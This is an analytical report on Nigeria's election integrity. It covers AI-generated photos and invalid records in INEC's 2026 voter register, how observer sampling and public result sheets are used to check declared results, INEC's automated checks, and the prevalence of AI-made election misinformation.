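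People soon found photographs that looked artificial. Many of the screenshots came from Edo State, and *Voters' register scandal* (Salaudeen, 2026) named Etsako West and Esan Central as areas where questionable records were reportedly found. Others complained of duplicate voters, strange names and dead people on the list. *INEC Probes Alleged AI Photos, Duplicate Voter Records In Register* (Ukanwa, 2026) also reported claims that several records shared one national identification number and that people who had registered could not find their names.

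On 27 October INEC replied that it had already flagged some questionable records during the local display, and that the online version did not reflect all the corrections under way. It opened an investigation into possible technical or procedural failures.

Three days later Bayode, the technology director, gave a franker account on Arise Television. He said some registration officers had used their own login details to add irregular records. Some of the photographs were AI-generated and others resulted from "very bad registration", according to Ayobami (2026), in *INEC blames registration officers for AI-generated photos in voters’ register*. Bayode said INEC knew what the officers had done and how, but he did not know why.

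On 11 November Mohammed Kudu Haruna, a national commissioner, confirmed that INEC had taken down "a lot of" AI-generated photographs, according to allAfrica. INEC has not published tests of individual photographs, so outsiders have to take its word for which ones AI made. But INEC's account is better evidence than a politician's claim that AI made an embarrassing video, because INEC was admitting misconduct by its own staff.

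### Registering a voter without fingerprints

INEC screens new registrations with its Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS). Such systems compare each person's biometric data with everyone else's. If someone registers twice under different names, the fingerprints should match and the software should flag both records for review.

INEC allows officers to register people who are missing some or all of their fingers without a full set of prints. According to *INEC flags 268 voter records over suspected AI-generated photos* (Innocent, 2026), Bayode said that officials had abused this exception. An officer could invent a voter without breaking into the database by logging in normally, marking the applicant as unable to give fingerprints, and supplying a photograph in place of a live person.

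A generated face suits this kind of fraud because it may match no other photograph in the register, whereas one copied from another voter might match the original. Without fingerprints either, a search for duplicates has very little to compare. Bayode said ABIS had nevertheless detected the irregularities. INEC has not explained whether the software identified artificial faces, flagged an unusual number of fingerprint exemptions or found the records in some other way.

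He also said INEC would remove faces that AI had generated entirely but keep genuine photographs that a phone had enhanced, because many phones improve pictures automatically. This rule is sensible because a woman whose phone has smoothed her skin is still a real voter, and she may not know that her camera used AI.

The rule is harder to apply from a picture alone, because a real person might submit a heavily altered portrait and a corrupt officer could attach an unaltered photograph of a stranger to an invented name. INEC needs to establish whether the registered person exists and is the person in the photograph. The surest way is to ask people whose registrations are in doubt to appear in person. INEC had announced a nationwide exercise in February 2026 to update voters' biometrics, but postponed it until after the elections because of objections that it was too close to them.

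### From 268 records to 1.6 million

On 1 November, Bayode told Channels Television that INEC was examining "all these 268 records" that ABIS had flagged as AI-generated or otherwise irregular. That would be about one in every 384,000 records on a register of 103 million.

The figure of 268 is almost certainly a thousand times too small. *INEC investigates officials over fake voter registrations* (Bakare, 2026) reported the next day that, according to Bayode, ABIS had flagged about 1.5 million of more than 11 million new registrations. The exact figures Amupitan gave on 9 November include 268,000. Bayode probably meant that number, which would be one in every 384 records on the register.

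The figures below come from THISDAY's *INEC Removes 1.6m Invalid Registrations From Voters Register* (2026) and cover people who registered between August 2025 and July 2026.

| Step | Records |
|---|---|
| New registrations collected | 11,088,238 |
| Flagged by ABIS at first | 1,545,052 |
| Confirmed invalid and left out before the October display | 1,277,052 |
| Reviewed after the display | 268,000 |
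| Removed after this review | 217,722 |
| Cleared and kept | 50,278 |
| Found invalid in additional screening | 113,886 |
| Total invalid registrations | 1,608,660 |

ABIS had flagged exactly 268,000 more records than INEC left out before the display. This suggests that the software had already flagged the disputed records and that INEC published them before deciding what to do with them. If so, this supports INEC's claim that it knew about the problem before the public outcry, but it also makes the publication harder to excuse.

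INEC later cleared 50,278 of the disputed records, almost one in five, so a flag does not prove that a voter is fake. The extra screening also found 113,886 invalid registrations that ABIS had not flagged at first, about 7% of all those found so far, and nobody knows how many both checks missed.

Nearly four-fifths of the 1.6 million names had never been in the published register, although news reports often described them all as removed from it. INEC removed 331,608 after the display. Some of the names belonged to real people, though a headline in The Sun called them "fake voters". Amupitan explained that many people who complained of missing names had moved house and, against procedure, registered again instead of transferring. ABIS cancelled the second registration and left them on the list at their old address, so they may go to the wrong polling unit on election day.

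The 1.6 million figure counts deleted records, not AI-generated faces. New Vision's *Nigeria purges 1.6 million names from voter register* (2026) noted that INEC did not specify whether or how anyone had used AI in those records. INEC has not given a number for AI-generated faces, and Haruna said only that there were "a lot".

Some of INEC's totals are also inconsistent. In October it announced 10,772,421 new registrations, but the figures for the three phases in *Nigeria's Registered Voters Rise to 103 Million* (Suleiman, 2026) add up to 10,601,098. By November the total was 11,088,238. INEC's combined total for invalid registrations and 873 records of dead voters, 1,609,553, is 20 too high. Late uploads and a typing error could explain these differences, but INEC should have reconciled them because it is asking the public to trust its clean-up.

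### Duplicate and dead voters from earlier years

Amupitan said that most of the duplicates and strange pictures on social media came from records made between 2011 and 2023. Realistic AI-generated faces became easily available to the public only around 2019, so pictures from before then need another explanation, such as a poor camera, a photograph of a photograph or a substituted portrait.

After this admission, INEC decided on 9 November to remove duplicates and obvious irregularities from the older records as well as the new ones. By 1 December it had found about 2.4 million invalid entries, which Amupitan described as double and triple registrations, according to allAfrica. He said removing them would reduce the register from 103 million to about 100 million.

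INEC removed 873 people whose deaths it had verified, but a very large number of dead people must still be on the register. Before the latest registration drive, it held more than 90 million people, some of whom had been on it since 2011. Even if only one in a thousand of them died each year, which is far below any realistic rate, there would be more than 90,000 deaths annually.

An invalid record does not by itself produce a vote. Amupitan pointed out that every voter must appear in person and pass the BVAS fingerprint or face check. This is an obstacle to using an invented voter's record, since no living person has a generated face. A substituted photograph may be more dangerous, because the person in it could try to pass the face check under someone else's name. An inflated register can also help hide fraud at a polling unit by making a very high number of votes look less suspicious.

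ThisDay's *As INEC's Credibility Hangs in the Balance* (2026) relayed social media reports that the polling unit of Edo's governor, Monday Okpebholo, had grown from 397 registered voters in 2024 to 4,783 in 2026. Another unit, Okoroiti, reportedly grew from 114 voters in 2023 to 888. The governor had promised Tinubu 2.5 million votes from Edo, and many people saw the increase as preparation for rigging. New housing or transfers from other units could also increase a unit's numbers, but twelvefold growth in two years is extraordinary. INEC could test these explanations by publishing how many of the additional voters were new and how many had transferred.

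### The officials and the demand for an outside inquiry

On 9 November Amupitan announced that INEC had identified 54 people in 10 states as "complicit". They were 19 permanent employees and 35 temporary staff, according to allAfrica, and by 1 December INEC had sent their details to law enforcement agencies. They face disciplinary proceedings and possible prosecution, but the accusations remain unproven. INEC has still not explained their motives or said whether anyone paid them. Salaudeen reported that people were also asking which politicians stood to benefit.

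Oby Ezekwesili, a former education minister, argued that INEC should not investigate itself. She called for an independent inquiry and suggested that Amupitan should resign, according to allAfrica. In her view, even ten false entries would compromise the register, because the principle matters more than the number.

She is right that INEC has a conflict of interest. It chose which records to examine, decided which were invalid and determined which officials were responsible, and it has an incentive to blame only a small group of junior staff. Her point about scale goes too far. Ten false entries scattered across the country could not decide a presidential election, though several thousand in one constituency might decide a smaller contest. An outside auditor would need to know the number and location of the invalid records.

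INEC's findings in this affair are still more credible than its April report, because they damaged INEC itself and anyone could look at the suspicious photographs on its website. Its duplicate counts are harder to check because only INEC has the fingerprints.

### False material from inside INEC

Amupitan warned in September about people using social media to deceive voters and discredit INEC. In the register affair, people authorised to use INEC's system put false material into an official record, and INEC published it on its own website. A fact-checker who compared one of the Edo screenshots with the official source would have found that they matched, so media literacy campaigns and quick rebuttals would not have helped.

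Some of the altered photographs came from members of the public, and Haruna said INEC might struggle to stop people from editing their own pictures before uploading them. But he said the misconduct by officials was "within our control". Amupitan promised stronger biometric capture and verification, according to allAfrica. INEC could also require a second official to approve any registration without fingerprints.

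INEC had warned about misinformation on social media, but ordinary users also exposed real faults there. Ezekwesili recalled that one person who pointed out suspicious photographs from an Edo polling unit was attacked by others who assumed he was working against INEC or the government.

### The register before certification

INEC plans to publish the final certified register on 15 December, 32 days before the presidential vote. It declared the clean-up of the new registrations complete on 9 November, but on 1 December Amupitan said the removal of the 2.4 million older entries was still under way. The remaining work includes making sure every approved change appears in the final version.

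Haste could also get genuine voters removed from the register, since almost a fifth of the records reviewed after the display turned out to be valid. If INEC puts the final register online in the same form, anyone who saved pages from the October version can check whether the suspicious Edo entries have gone and whether real neighbours are still listed. A genuine voter who finds on 15 December that their name has disappeared will have about a month to get it restored.

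## Checking a declared result by sampling and by public result sheets

Even if the register is clean and officials count honestly at every polling unit, someone can still change the totals during collation or post an invented total before INEC declares the real one. To detect this, observers can estimate the overall result from a random sample of polling units, and anyone can add up the result sheets on IReV. Observer groups used both methods on the Osun governorship election of August 2026, and INEC's declared result was consistent with both checks.

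### Estimating a state from 289 polling units

Yiaga Africa calls its sampling method Process and Results Verification for Transparency (PRVT). Observer groups elsewhere call it a quick count or a parallel vote tabulation. Each sampled polling unit has an observer who stays the whole day and reports the result the presiding officer announces. The observers do not count ballots themselves or ask anyone how they voted, as the Transition Monitoring Group's *Verification Statement of the Official 2015 Presidential Results* (2015) explained for an earlier Nigerian count.

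In Osun, Yiaga Africa stationed 300 observers at 300 units across all 30 local government areas, and 289 of the units reported, according to allAfrica. The estimate is a single division:

party's share = the party's votes in all sampled units ÷ all valid votes in those units

Adding up the votes before calculating a party's share weights each polling unit by the number of votes cast there. If a party wins 210 of 400 votes at one unit and 90 of 100 at another, it has 300 of 500 votes, or 60%. Averaging the two units' percentages, 52.5% and 90%, would give about 71%.

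A different sample would have given a slightly different answer, so the estimate needs a margin of error:

margin ≈ 1.96 × s ÷ √n

Here n is the number of units and s is the spread (standard deviation) of the party's share across units. The multiplier 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. If observers drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure.

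Arise News' *Yiaga Africa* (2026) gives the estimates for the three leading parties.

| Party | Estimate | Range | INEC's declared share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | 52.1% | 50.3–54.0% | 51.9% |
| APC | 44.9% | 43.0–46.8% | 45.2% |
| ADC | 1.7% | 1.4–2.1% | 1.7% |

Accord's range extends about 1.85 points on either side of its midpoint. The square root of 289 is 17, so the formula implies a spread of 1.85 × 17 ÷ 1.96, or about 16 points. This means Accord's share at a typical polling unit was about 16 points above or below its statewide share, which is believable in a state where both sides have strongholds.

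This calculation assumes the ranges are 95% intervals, but the press reports of Yiaga Africa's statement do not give the confidence level. The Guardian Nigeria's *Osun Poll* calls the turnout range a "confidence interval" without giving a percentage. The implied spread would be 19 points for 90% intervals and 12 points for 99% intervals.

The formula also assumes a simple random draw, whereas Nigerian observer groups spread their samples geographically. In 2015 the Transition Monitoring Group gave every region, state and local government area its proportional share of the sample. The South West, for example, had 20.6% of the country's polling units and 20.6% of the sampled ones. Leadership quotes Yiaga Africa describing a "representative random sample" of 300 units covering every local government area of Ondo State. This design prevents a sample from missing a party's home area by chance.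 It also means the 16 points mostly reflect differences within local government areas, and the spread across the whole state may have been larger.

With an average of 262 valid votes per polling unit, Yiaga Africa's sample contained roughly 75,000 ballots. If that many voters had been picked independently, the margin of error would have been under 0.4 points. The actual margin was about five times as wide because people who vote at the same place tend to vote alike, so the 200th ballot from a village adds little information to the first 50. Covering more polling units therefore improves the estimate far more than covering busier ones.

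### How much fraud would have shown

All three official shares fell within the ranges. Yiaga Africa concluded that they would have fallen outside if officials had "significantly altered" the results at the collation centres. One can work out how many votes count as significant from the official total of 985,079 valid votes, which allAfrica reports.

Adeleke had 511,067 votes. If a collation officer had moved about 15,600 of them to the APC, Accord's share would have dropped below 50.3%, the bottom of its range in the sample. Reversing the outcome would have required moving more than 33,000. The sample would therefore have exposed a reversal, but not a transfer of 10,000 votes, which would have left both parties' shares inside their ranges.

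The 11 sampled units that did not report are a smaller worry. Even if Accord's share in those units was 20 points lower than elsewhere, including them would have lowered its estimated share by only about 0.7 points.

### Adding up the sheets with 471 missing

On election night the public could see result sheets on the portal but had no sample estimate. Uploads stalled at 8:48 p.m. with 3,292 of the 3,763 sheets online and resumed at about 11:50 p.m., according to *INEC Passes Integrity Test in Osun Poll* (Salaam, 2026). Peoples Gazette's own check of the portal found the same number of sheets (*OsunDecides*, 2026). Ajasa reported 439,132 votes for Accord and 379,255 for the APC at that stage, a lead of 59,877.

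To tie, the APC had to beat Accord by an average of about 127 votes (59,877 ÷ 471) in each missing unit. The two parties together had averaged 249 votes per unit on the uploaded sheets. If the missing units were the same size, the APC needed to win them by about 188 to 61 on average. That is 76% of the two-party vote, compared with the 46% it had won in the rest of the state.

The figure of 127 is reliable only if each image of a result sheet belongs to the right polling unit and shows what officials counted there, and if the figures on it stay unchanged through collation. The newspaper also has to have added up thousands of handwritten numbers correctly, which cannot be assumed because news organisations published conflicting totals that night.

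Calling such a comeback unlikely also assumes that the missing units resembled the others, and they might not have. Late sheets often come from places with poor network coverage, and section 60(3) of the Electoral Act allows the paper form to prevail where communication fails. At Oyetola's polling unit, the APC won by 242 votes to none, and 471 units like that would have been more than enough to reverse the lead. A careful reader would therefore check which local government areas the missing units were in before ruling out a comeback.

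If Ajasa's count was right, INEC's declared totals imply that the last 471 units gave Accord 71,935 votes and the APC 65,560. These units were somewhat larger than average, and Accord won them too, by about 14 votes per unit overall.

The same arithmetic can test an invented total, whether or not someone used AI to invent it. If a message at 10 p.m. had announced that the APC had won with 520,000 votes, the party would have needed 140,745 more than the 379,255 it had on the uploaded sheets. That is 299 votes from each of the remaining 471 units, but the average polling unit in Osun had only 269 accredited voters in total. A claimed score below a party's running total would be even easier to reject, since later sheets can only add votes.

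### A complete count, and its loose ends

After the election, the observation project EveryVotes checked the result sheets for 3,749 of the 3,763 polling units. It found the same winner as INEC and almost exactly the same margin, according to a separate article in The Guardian Nigeria's *Osun Poll* coverage. This check does not depend on sampling, and it is the strongest public evidence that INEC's total for Osun matched its polling unit sheets.

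The project also published its problems, but not all of its explanations are adequate. Its party totals were about 2% below INEC's, which it attributed to the 14 units it had not yet included. But 14 average units would have fewer than 3,700 valid votes, or 0.4% of the total. To account for the whole gap, they would have needed to average more than 1,300 votes each. Most of the shortfall probably came from sheets that EveryVotes misread or could not read.

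EveryVotes also found that the number of accredited voters written on the paper sheets differed from INEC's official total by about 4%, or about 40,000 people, and concluded that the paper and electronic records do not fully agree. A real mismatch of that size would be serious, but the error may lie in the project's reading of the sheets rather than in INEC's records. The project said it had over-read the figures on a few sheets, which made its turnout estimate two points too high. Two points of turnout in Osun is about 47,000 people, so the two discrepancies may well be the same. INEC could settle this by publishing the BVAS accreditation figure for each polling unit next to its sheet.

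At six polling units, the portal contained the same result sheet more than once, with nothing to show which copy was current. EveryVotes asked INEC to publish IReV as a machine-readable dataset, with a time stamp on every upload and a record of every replacement. Anyone could then check the total in seconds and see whether a sheet had been replaced.

### The 2023 presidential election

The national result in 2023 also passed Yiaga Africa's test. Its observers reported results from 1,453 of 1,507 sampled polling units, and Yiaga Africa's *Post-Election Statement on the 2023 Presidential Election* (2023) estimated 34.4% to 37.4% for Tinubu's APC, 28.3% to 31.1% for Atiku's PDP and 24.2% to 28.4% for Obi's Labour Party. The official shares of 36.6%, 29% and 25% were within these ranges. Since the bottom of Tinubu's range was more than three points above the top of Atiku's, the sample also supported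 declaring Tinubu the winner.

Yiaga Africa sampled five times as many polling units as it later did in Osun, yet Tinubu's range was only slightly narrower because his vote share varied more between units. By the formula, his margin of error of 1.5 points implies a spread of about 29 points between units, nearly twice Accord's in Osun, because Nigerians in different regions vote very differently.

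In two states the official result did not match the sample.

| State and party | INEC's declared share | Yiaga Africa's estimate | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, APC | 44.2% | 21.7% ± 5.0 | No |
| Rivers, Labour | 33.4% | 50.8% ± 10.6 | No |
| Rivers, PDP | 16.9% | 22.2% ± 6.5 | Yes |
| Imo, APC | 14.2% | 5.1% ± 2.3 | No |
| Imo, Labour | 77.1% | 88.1% ± 3.8 | No |
| Imo, PDP | 6.5% | 5.7% ± 2.3 | Yes |

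A few mismatches are normal. Checking three parties in 36 states and the capital takes 111 comparisons, and with 95% intervals, five or six can be expected to fail by chance. But chance failures are usually narrow, and in Rivers the APC's official share was 22.5 points above the estimate, more than four times the margin. Obi won Imo in both the official result and the sample, but in Rivers Tinubu won the official result while the sample had Obi well ahead.

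The BBC then used public result sheets to check the declared result in Rivers, in an investigation that BusinessDay republished. BBC journalists looked for the sheets from all 6,866 polling units in the state and added up those they could read. Tinubu's official total was about 106,000 votes higher than their count, and Obi's was more than 50,000 lower.

The sheets for about 17% of the polling units were missing, and another 5% were too blurred to read. Missing sheets could explain why Tinubu's official total was higher than the BBC's count, but not why Obi's was lower, because extra sheets could not have reduced his count. In the Obio/Akpor area, the BBC counted 74,033 votes for Obi, while INEC declared 3,829.

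For another area, Oyigbo, the journalists found photographs of the signed collation form, which closely matched their own count for the two leading candidates. The form gave Tinubu 2,731 votes and Obi 22,289, but the official presenting the result on live television read out 16,630 for Tinubu and 10,784 for Obi. The college he said he worked for told the BBC it had no record of him. INEC's spokesman in the state said it had taken on some people without checking their identity documents because it was short of time and staff. INEC's headquarters declined to comment because of the court cases.

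This is the best-documented case of a fabricated total in recent Nigerian elections. Two independent methods supported the same conclusion. The false figures came through INEC's own collation process and required neither AI nor a forged document.

Yiaga Africa's national estimate could not have detected the altered results in Rivers. The 106,000 votes involved amounted to less than half a percentage point nationally, and Yiaga's estimated range for Tinubu was three points wide. Tinubu beat Atiku by 1.8 million votes, or about 7.6 points, and the BBC agreed that the alterations would not have changed the national outcome.

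Discrepancies in individual states could matter more in another year, because the constitution also requires a winning presidential candidate to get at least a quarter of the votes in two-thirds of the states. Yiaga Africa estimated that Tinubu's share in Rivers was most likely below a quarter, but the official result put it far above. When a candidate's share is close to 25%, a state estimate with a five-point margin of error is too imprecise to check whether the candidate reached the threshold.

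### When observers verify the winner but not the numbers

Observers can call a result verified when their sample supports the order of the candidates but not their vote shares. In 2015 the Transition Monitoring Group estimated that Muhammadu Buhari of the APC had 59.4% of the vote, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. INEC announced 53.9%. The group acknowledged that the official shares of both leading parties were outside its ranges, but declared that it "confidently verifies the accuracy of the official results" because the candidates finished in the same order.

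In its statement, the group attributed much of the gap to inflated turnout in the South South region. Official turnout there was 55.9%, but the group estimated 40.6%, with a margin of error of 4.5 points, and concluded that someone had inflated the figure by at least 10.8 points during collation. The evidence supported Buhari's victory but not the accuracy of the official figures, so parties on either side of a dispute over the result could have quoted parts of the statement.

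Turnout estimates depend on which version of the register is used, because turnout is the number of voters divided by the number of people registered. After the Ekiti governorship election in June 2026, Yiaga Africa criticised the way INEC had calculated turnout, according to News Times' *Ekiti Poll* (2026). The choice of register will matter again in January. If 30.9 million people vote, turnout is 30% on a register of 103 million and 30.9% on one of 100 million. That difference is almost as large as Yiaga Africa's margin for national turnout in 2023, which was one percentage point, so dividing by the register from before the clean-up could make a genuine result look suspicious.

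### Limits of the sample

PRVT's main weakness as a defence against fabricated results is that its ranges come out late. In Osun, Yiaga Africa published them on Sunday, hours after INEC had declared the winner. In 2023 it published them on 1 March, four days after the vote, and TechCabal's *The citizen-led platform trying to make Nigeria’s vote collation transparent* (2026) describes how vote-counting videos and photographs of result sheets filled social media in the meantime. A false total is most likely to be believed during those hours or days, before there is an official figure to compare it with.

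During the Anambra governorship election of November 2025, Yiaga Africa estimated turnout at between 20.3% and 22.9% while collation was still going on, and the official figure was 21.4%, according to NDI's *Yiaga Africa’s Data Centre During the 2025 Anambra Governorship Election*. A turnout range can expose a fabricated total that has too many votes, but it does not show who won. Publishing an estimate of the parties' vote shares that early would be more useful but also more dangerous, because in a close race it could become another unofficial result for each side to claim.

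Parties have already misused Yiaga Africa's findings after an election. Legit.ng's *Our Findings Did Not Declare You Winner* reports that the organisation rebuked Oyetola and the APC over their use of its findings on the 2022 Osun election. Yiaga Africa said the findings were consistent with INEC's declared result.

The method also depends on observers being able to do their work. Yiaga Africa said in its *Results Verification Statement on the November 2023 Governorship Elections* (2023) that it could not verify the outcome in Imo because data from its sample was missing and its observers had recorded many critical incidents. Violence that keeps observers away can therefore prevent this check from detecting a false result in the places where fraud may be most likely.

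A match does not show how voters made up their minds. A bought vote that officials count correctly appears in the sample, on the result sheet and in the official total. Yiaga Africa stressed this limit in Osun, where it received widespread reports of vote buying, and EveryVotes recorded inducement or interference by party agents at about two in five of the polling units it observed.

PRVT is little better at detecting a dishonest count. If officers stuff ballot boxes and announce the result, the observer reports the false figures. In 2023 Yiaga Africa's observers saw turnout above 100% at eight polling units, about 0.5% of the sample. If the sample was representative, that would mean nearly 1,000 units nationwide, though with only eight cases the real number could easily be half or double that.

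Observers report the announced figure, so if enough officers announce one result and write down another, the official total will differ from the sample's estimate. But someone who adds up the sheets on IReV would see only the false figures. In 91% of the sampled units in Osun, officials also posted the result publicly, which lets voters at a single polling unit photograph it and compare it with the upload.

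### Yiaga Africa's dashboard

Few voters will add up thousands of result sheets themselves, so Yiaga Africa does it for them with its Election Result Analysis Dashboard (ERAD). It launched the dashboard with Channels Television for the 2022 Ekiti and Osun elections. According to Yiaga Africa's *Is Electronic Transmission of Election Results a Game Changer?* (2023), clerks at the time downloaded the sheets from IReV, data operators typed in the figures, and other staff checked the entries before the totals went on air.

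In Osun the team could use 3,676 of the 3,763 sheets. The other 87 were blurred or cut off, or the officer had photographed the wrong document, sometimes a handwritten note cancelling the result. The report gives no error rate for the typing. Its only comparison with INEC is on rejected ballots, where the dashboard total was 21,886 and INEC announced 18,674.

The dashboard found 3,212 more rejected ballots than INEC despite covering fewer polling units, so the unusable sheets cannot explain the difference. Missing sheets could not explain Obi's lost votes in Rivers for the same reason. Officials may have corrected figures during collation, or clerks may have misread some sheets. Even a checked transcription can therefore differ from the official record by thousands of ballots, though Yiaga Africa still judged INEC's result consistent with the votes cast at the polling units.

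Yiaga Africa used a newer version, ERAD 2.0, in Ekiti in June 2026. *EU Team Assesses Election Result Analysis Dashboard Centre In Ekiti* (Elijah, 2026) reports that the European Union funds it. Yiaga Africa also planned to use AI to examine the Osun results in August. The public accounts of that work contain no measure of how often the software misreads a figure.

The dashboard depends on the result sheets INEC uploads, however accurately it reads them. On 1 March 2023, only 73% of the presidential sheets were online, and TechCabal puts the figure at 94.68% two months later. TheCable's *INEC’s broken promises, altered voting tallies, poor electoral oversight* reports that more than 14,000 of the uploaded sheets were too blurry to read and almost 4,000 lacked the required signatures. PRVT avoids this problem because its observers send their own reports from the polling units, which is the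 best reason to run both checks.

TechCabal also describes E Don Kast, a platform where voters can upload results from their own polling units. It could fill gaps while the portal is slow. But volunteers choose where they report from, so the margin-of-error formula would not apply to their uploads, and a thousand uploads from Lagos would be of little use for estimating the result in Kano.

### INEC's own automated checks

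INEC says it uses AI for part of this work. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, wrote Arizona State University's *Country Profile* of Nigeria mainly from interviews with election officials who work on AI. According to the profile, INEC's results management system uses AI to check that the figures on a polling unit's result sheet match those submitted to IReV before the first level of collation. INEC also wants the software to monitor whether uploads are complete and how the system performs under peak load.

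The profile attributes the 2023 upload failure to a "back-end configuration error", a more specific explanation than the volume of data that INEC's officials cited in November 2026. Reconciling the two explanations would require an outside audit.

INEC's other accounts make it hard to tell what the software does. Newstrends' *INEC’s New BVAS Update Will Automatically Reject Mismatched Polling Unit Results* quotes Wilfred Ifogah, a deputy director at INEC, as saying that the updated BVAS reads the figures on the photographed sheet and blocks the upload if they differ from what the officer typed. Reading handwritten figures requires AI. But when Amupitan described the device's validation checks to his state commissioners on 25 February 2026, he listed only arithmetic checks, which don't require it.

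The disputed sheet from Kwali would have been a good test of this check. People read its corrected score as 1,219, but the officer had meant 121. If the software had misread it the same way, it should have found a mismatch and blocked the sheet, yet the sheet reached the portal. Either the software read the crossed-out digit correctly, or it was not comparing the handwriting at all. INEC's explanation of the case did not mention the check.

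INEC tested the update at 289 polling units in the capital before the February election, and officials said the trial showed that it could identify discrepancies. Neither Newstrends nor the International IDEA profile gives an error rate, and even a low one could produce many false alarms. Suppose the software misreads one handwritten figure in 1,000, and each presidential sheet has 20 figures. It would then misread something on about 2% of the sheets, or some 3,500 nationwide. If one sheet in 1,000 contained a real mismatch, there would be fewer than 200 genuine cases among those false alarms. Officers would spend time retyping correct results, or learn to ignore the warning.

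In August, too, some officers did not use the electronic form. Salaam reports that Yiaga Africa's observers in Osun saw presiding officers transfer the result to the form at 87% of the sampled units.

Even a perfect AI check would protect only the first step, from the paper sheet to the portal. In Rivers in 2023, the sheets on the portal were good enough for journalists to reconstruct the vote, but the figures changed after the local government results had been written down. INEC has not announced any AI check on the unpublished ward, local government and state forms.

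## How common AI fakes are and what voters think

On 2 December Amupitan said that people routinely use AI to confuse Nigerians about voting procedures. Public debate tends to mix up how many fakes are circulating, how many people see them, and how many people worry about them. Nigeria has surveys of worry and scattered figures on audiences, but hardly any data on the number of fakes, which makes his claim hard to test.

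### AI's share of the false claims that fact-checkers find

No Nigerian fact-checking service seems to have published how many election claims it checked in 2025 and 2026 and what share involved AI. The closest alternative is a log of claims that could be counted, which the Nigerian Fact-checkers' Coalition kept during the Osun governorship election in August. According to RoundCheck's *NFC opens situation rooms, warns of misinformation ahead of Osun governorship election* (2026), the coalition's members include RoundCheck, WikkiTimes and FactWatch, and they had worked together on the Ekiti election in June.

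The election-day log has 13 claims, and the next day's log has at least one more. Only one of these, an image of Donald Trump as an election observer, is a suspected AI fake, so AI's share was at most one in 14, or about 7%. This figure is very imprecise. Even if the coalition had picked its claims at random, one in 14 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about a third.

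Many of the other claims did not need AI. One X user wrote that APC thugs had carried away election materials in Boripe. According to Dubawa, the coalition asked INEC and the police in the state, and neither had received such a report. Two days before the vote, a video of a woman handing out cash circulated as proof that an Osun candidate's wife was buying votes. Dubawa identified her in its pre-election log as the wife of an APC candidate in Nasarawa, a different state.

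CDD Fact Check lists a similar mixture from Ekiti and Osun. Of four neighbouring entries from the summer of 2026, one is about an AI-generated image of a long queue, captioned as Ekiti people waiting to sell their votes. The other three are about a governor's supposed arrival in Osun, the distribution of voter cards, and voters showing off food. One in four is a much higher share than in the Osun logs, but four entries are far too few to generalise from.

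Other lists can't show what share of misinformation is made with AI because of how they were compiled. Anjorin's *Six AI-generated deepfakes that deceived Nigerians in 2025* includes only AI fakes. Dubawa's *Roundup* (2026) covers five claims from one week and describes AI content, edited pictures and genuine information taken out of context. Its first item is a rumour that WhatsApp would charge Nigerians 14 naira per message.

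Observers have made stronger statements about AI's share of misinformation, but without usable numbers. First Daily's *Misinformation Threatens Osun Elections, KDI Urges Voter Vigilance* (2026) reports that an official of the observer group KDI blamed AI for "a significant portion" of the misinformation the group had recorded in December 2025. The Centre for Crisis Communication, which supports the military and intelligence services, monitors the media with its own AI platform. *AI-Driven Disinformation Threatens Nigeria’s 2027 Elections, Social Stability and Economy, Warns CCC* (Osasome, 2026) reports the centre's warning about deepfakes and forged documents but gives no count of either.

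Global figures for deepfake growth are a poor guide to the growth of political fakes. Dubawa cites a report by the consultancy Deloitte that deepfake content grew by 550% between 2019 and 2023. But the same report classed 98% of deepfakes as adult material, so political fakes could have grown much faster or much more slowly without noticeably changing the total.

### What fact-checkers miss

Even a complete archive of fact-checks would not show what share of falsehoods is AI-made, because fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading, could do harm and can be tested. They are more likely to check an AI video of a president than a typed rumour about one ward.

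Suppose 1,000 false claims circulate during a campaign and AI produced 100 of them. If fact-checkers examine half of the AI fakes and a tenth of the rest, they publish 50 checks on AI fakes and 90 on other false claims. AI fakes then make up 36% of the published checks but only 10% of the false claims in circulation. Published checks can also understate AI's share. If most of the AI fakes are voice notes in private groups and fact-checkers find only five of them, along with the same 90 other claims, AI fakes make up 5% of the published checks.

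Dubawa said the coalition in Osun was monitoring "public interactions", which leaves out private ones. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them, so the company can't scan a private group for deepfakes or attach a warning label to one. A fact-checker learns of a fake there only if someone in the group shares it outside the group.

Dubawa describes the spread of an AI-generated video from June 2025 that showed soldiers guarding cattle in a town where gunmen had just killed more than 100 people. A woman from the town, whom Dubawa calls Enoche, saw it on Facebook and sent it to a fact-checker she knew; otherwise, her copy would have gone unrecorded. By the time she sent it, the video had moved from WhatsApp to Telegram.

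SBM Intelligence, a Nigerian firm that studies markets and security, argues that fact-checkers work mostly in English and INEC monitors content almost entirely in English, although convincing AI content is now easy to produce in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin. A low count of fakes in those languages may therefore mean that few people are looking for them.

Yiaga Africa's observers at polling units don't fill these gaps, because they are not there to record what voters have on their phones.

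### How many people see them

The number of fakes would not show how many people saw them, because a few fakes get most of the attention. Dubawa's review of 2025 gives view counts for four of the political fakes it describes. Together they had about 1.5 million views, and 57% of those were for one fake clip of Donald Trump announcing new immigration rules for Nigerians.

Even if each of those 1.5 million views came from a different registered voter, the clips would have reached only about 1.5% of registered voters. The audience could be smaller, since people watch clips more than once and some viewers live abroad. It could also be much larger, because these counts leave out copies on WhatsApp.

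Platform statistics show how many people a fake could reach. Financial Nigeria, citing a study by Bloomwit Africa, reports that 96.5% of Nigerian internet users use WhatsApp and 89.7% use TikTok. The average user spends roughly 29 hours a week on social media. But most of that time may go on football, family and work, so the figures don't measure how often people see political fakes.

Dubawa cites unnamed studies in which about 75% of Nigerians reported encountering misleading content online and 68% admitted to believing and acting on fake news. These figures cover every kind of falsehood, not just AI fakes, and Dubawa does not explain whether the 68% refers to everyone or only to those who had encountered such content. Surveys that ask people whether they have seen deepfakes will also miss some, because people who mistake a deepfake for a genuine recording won't report it, and they will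 miss more as the fakes become more convincing.

### SBM's survey on AI and the election

SBM Intelligence surveyed 829 people in eight states, covering all six of Nigeria's geopolitical zones, in April and May 2026. Its report, *The Algorithm and the Ballot Box* (2026), found that 66.5% were extremely or very concerned about AI-generated political misinformation. The firm found this concern across age groups, genders and levels of education.

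Social media was the main source of political news for 52.1%. Dubawa's review gives a higher figure, 64%, for Nigerians who rely on social media for political news, but that may include people whose main source is something else.

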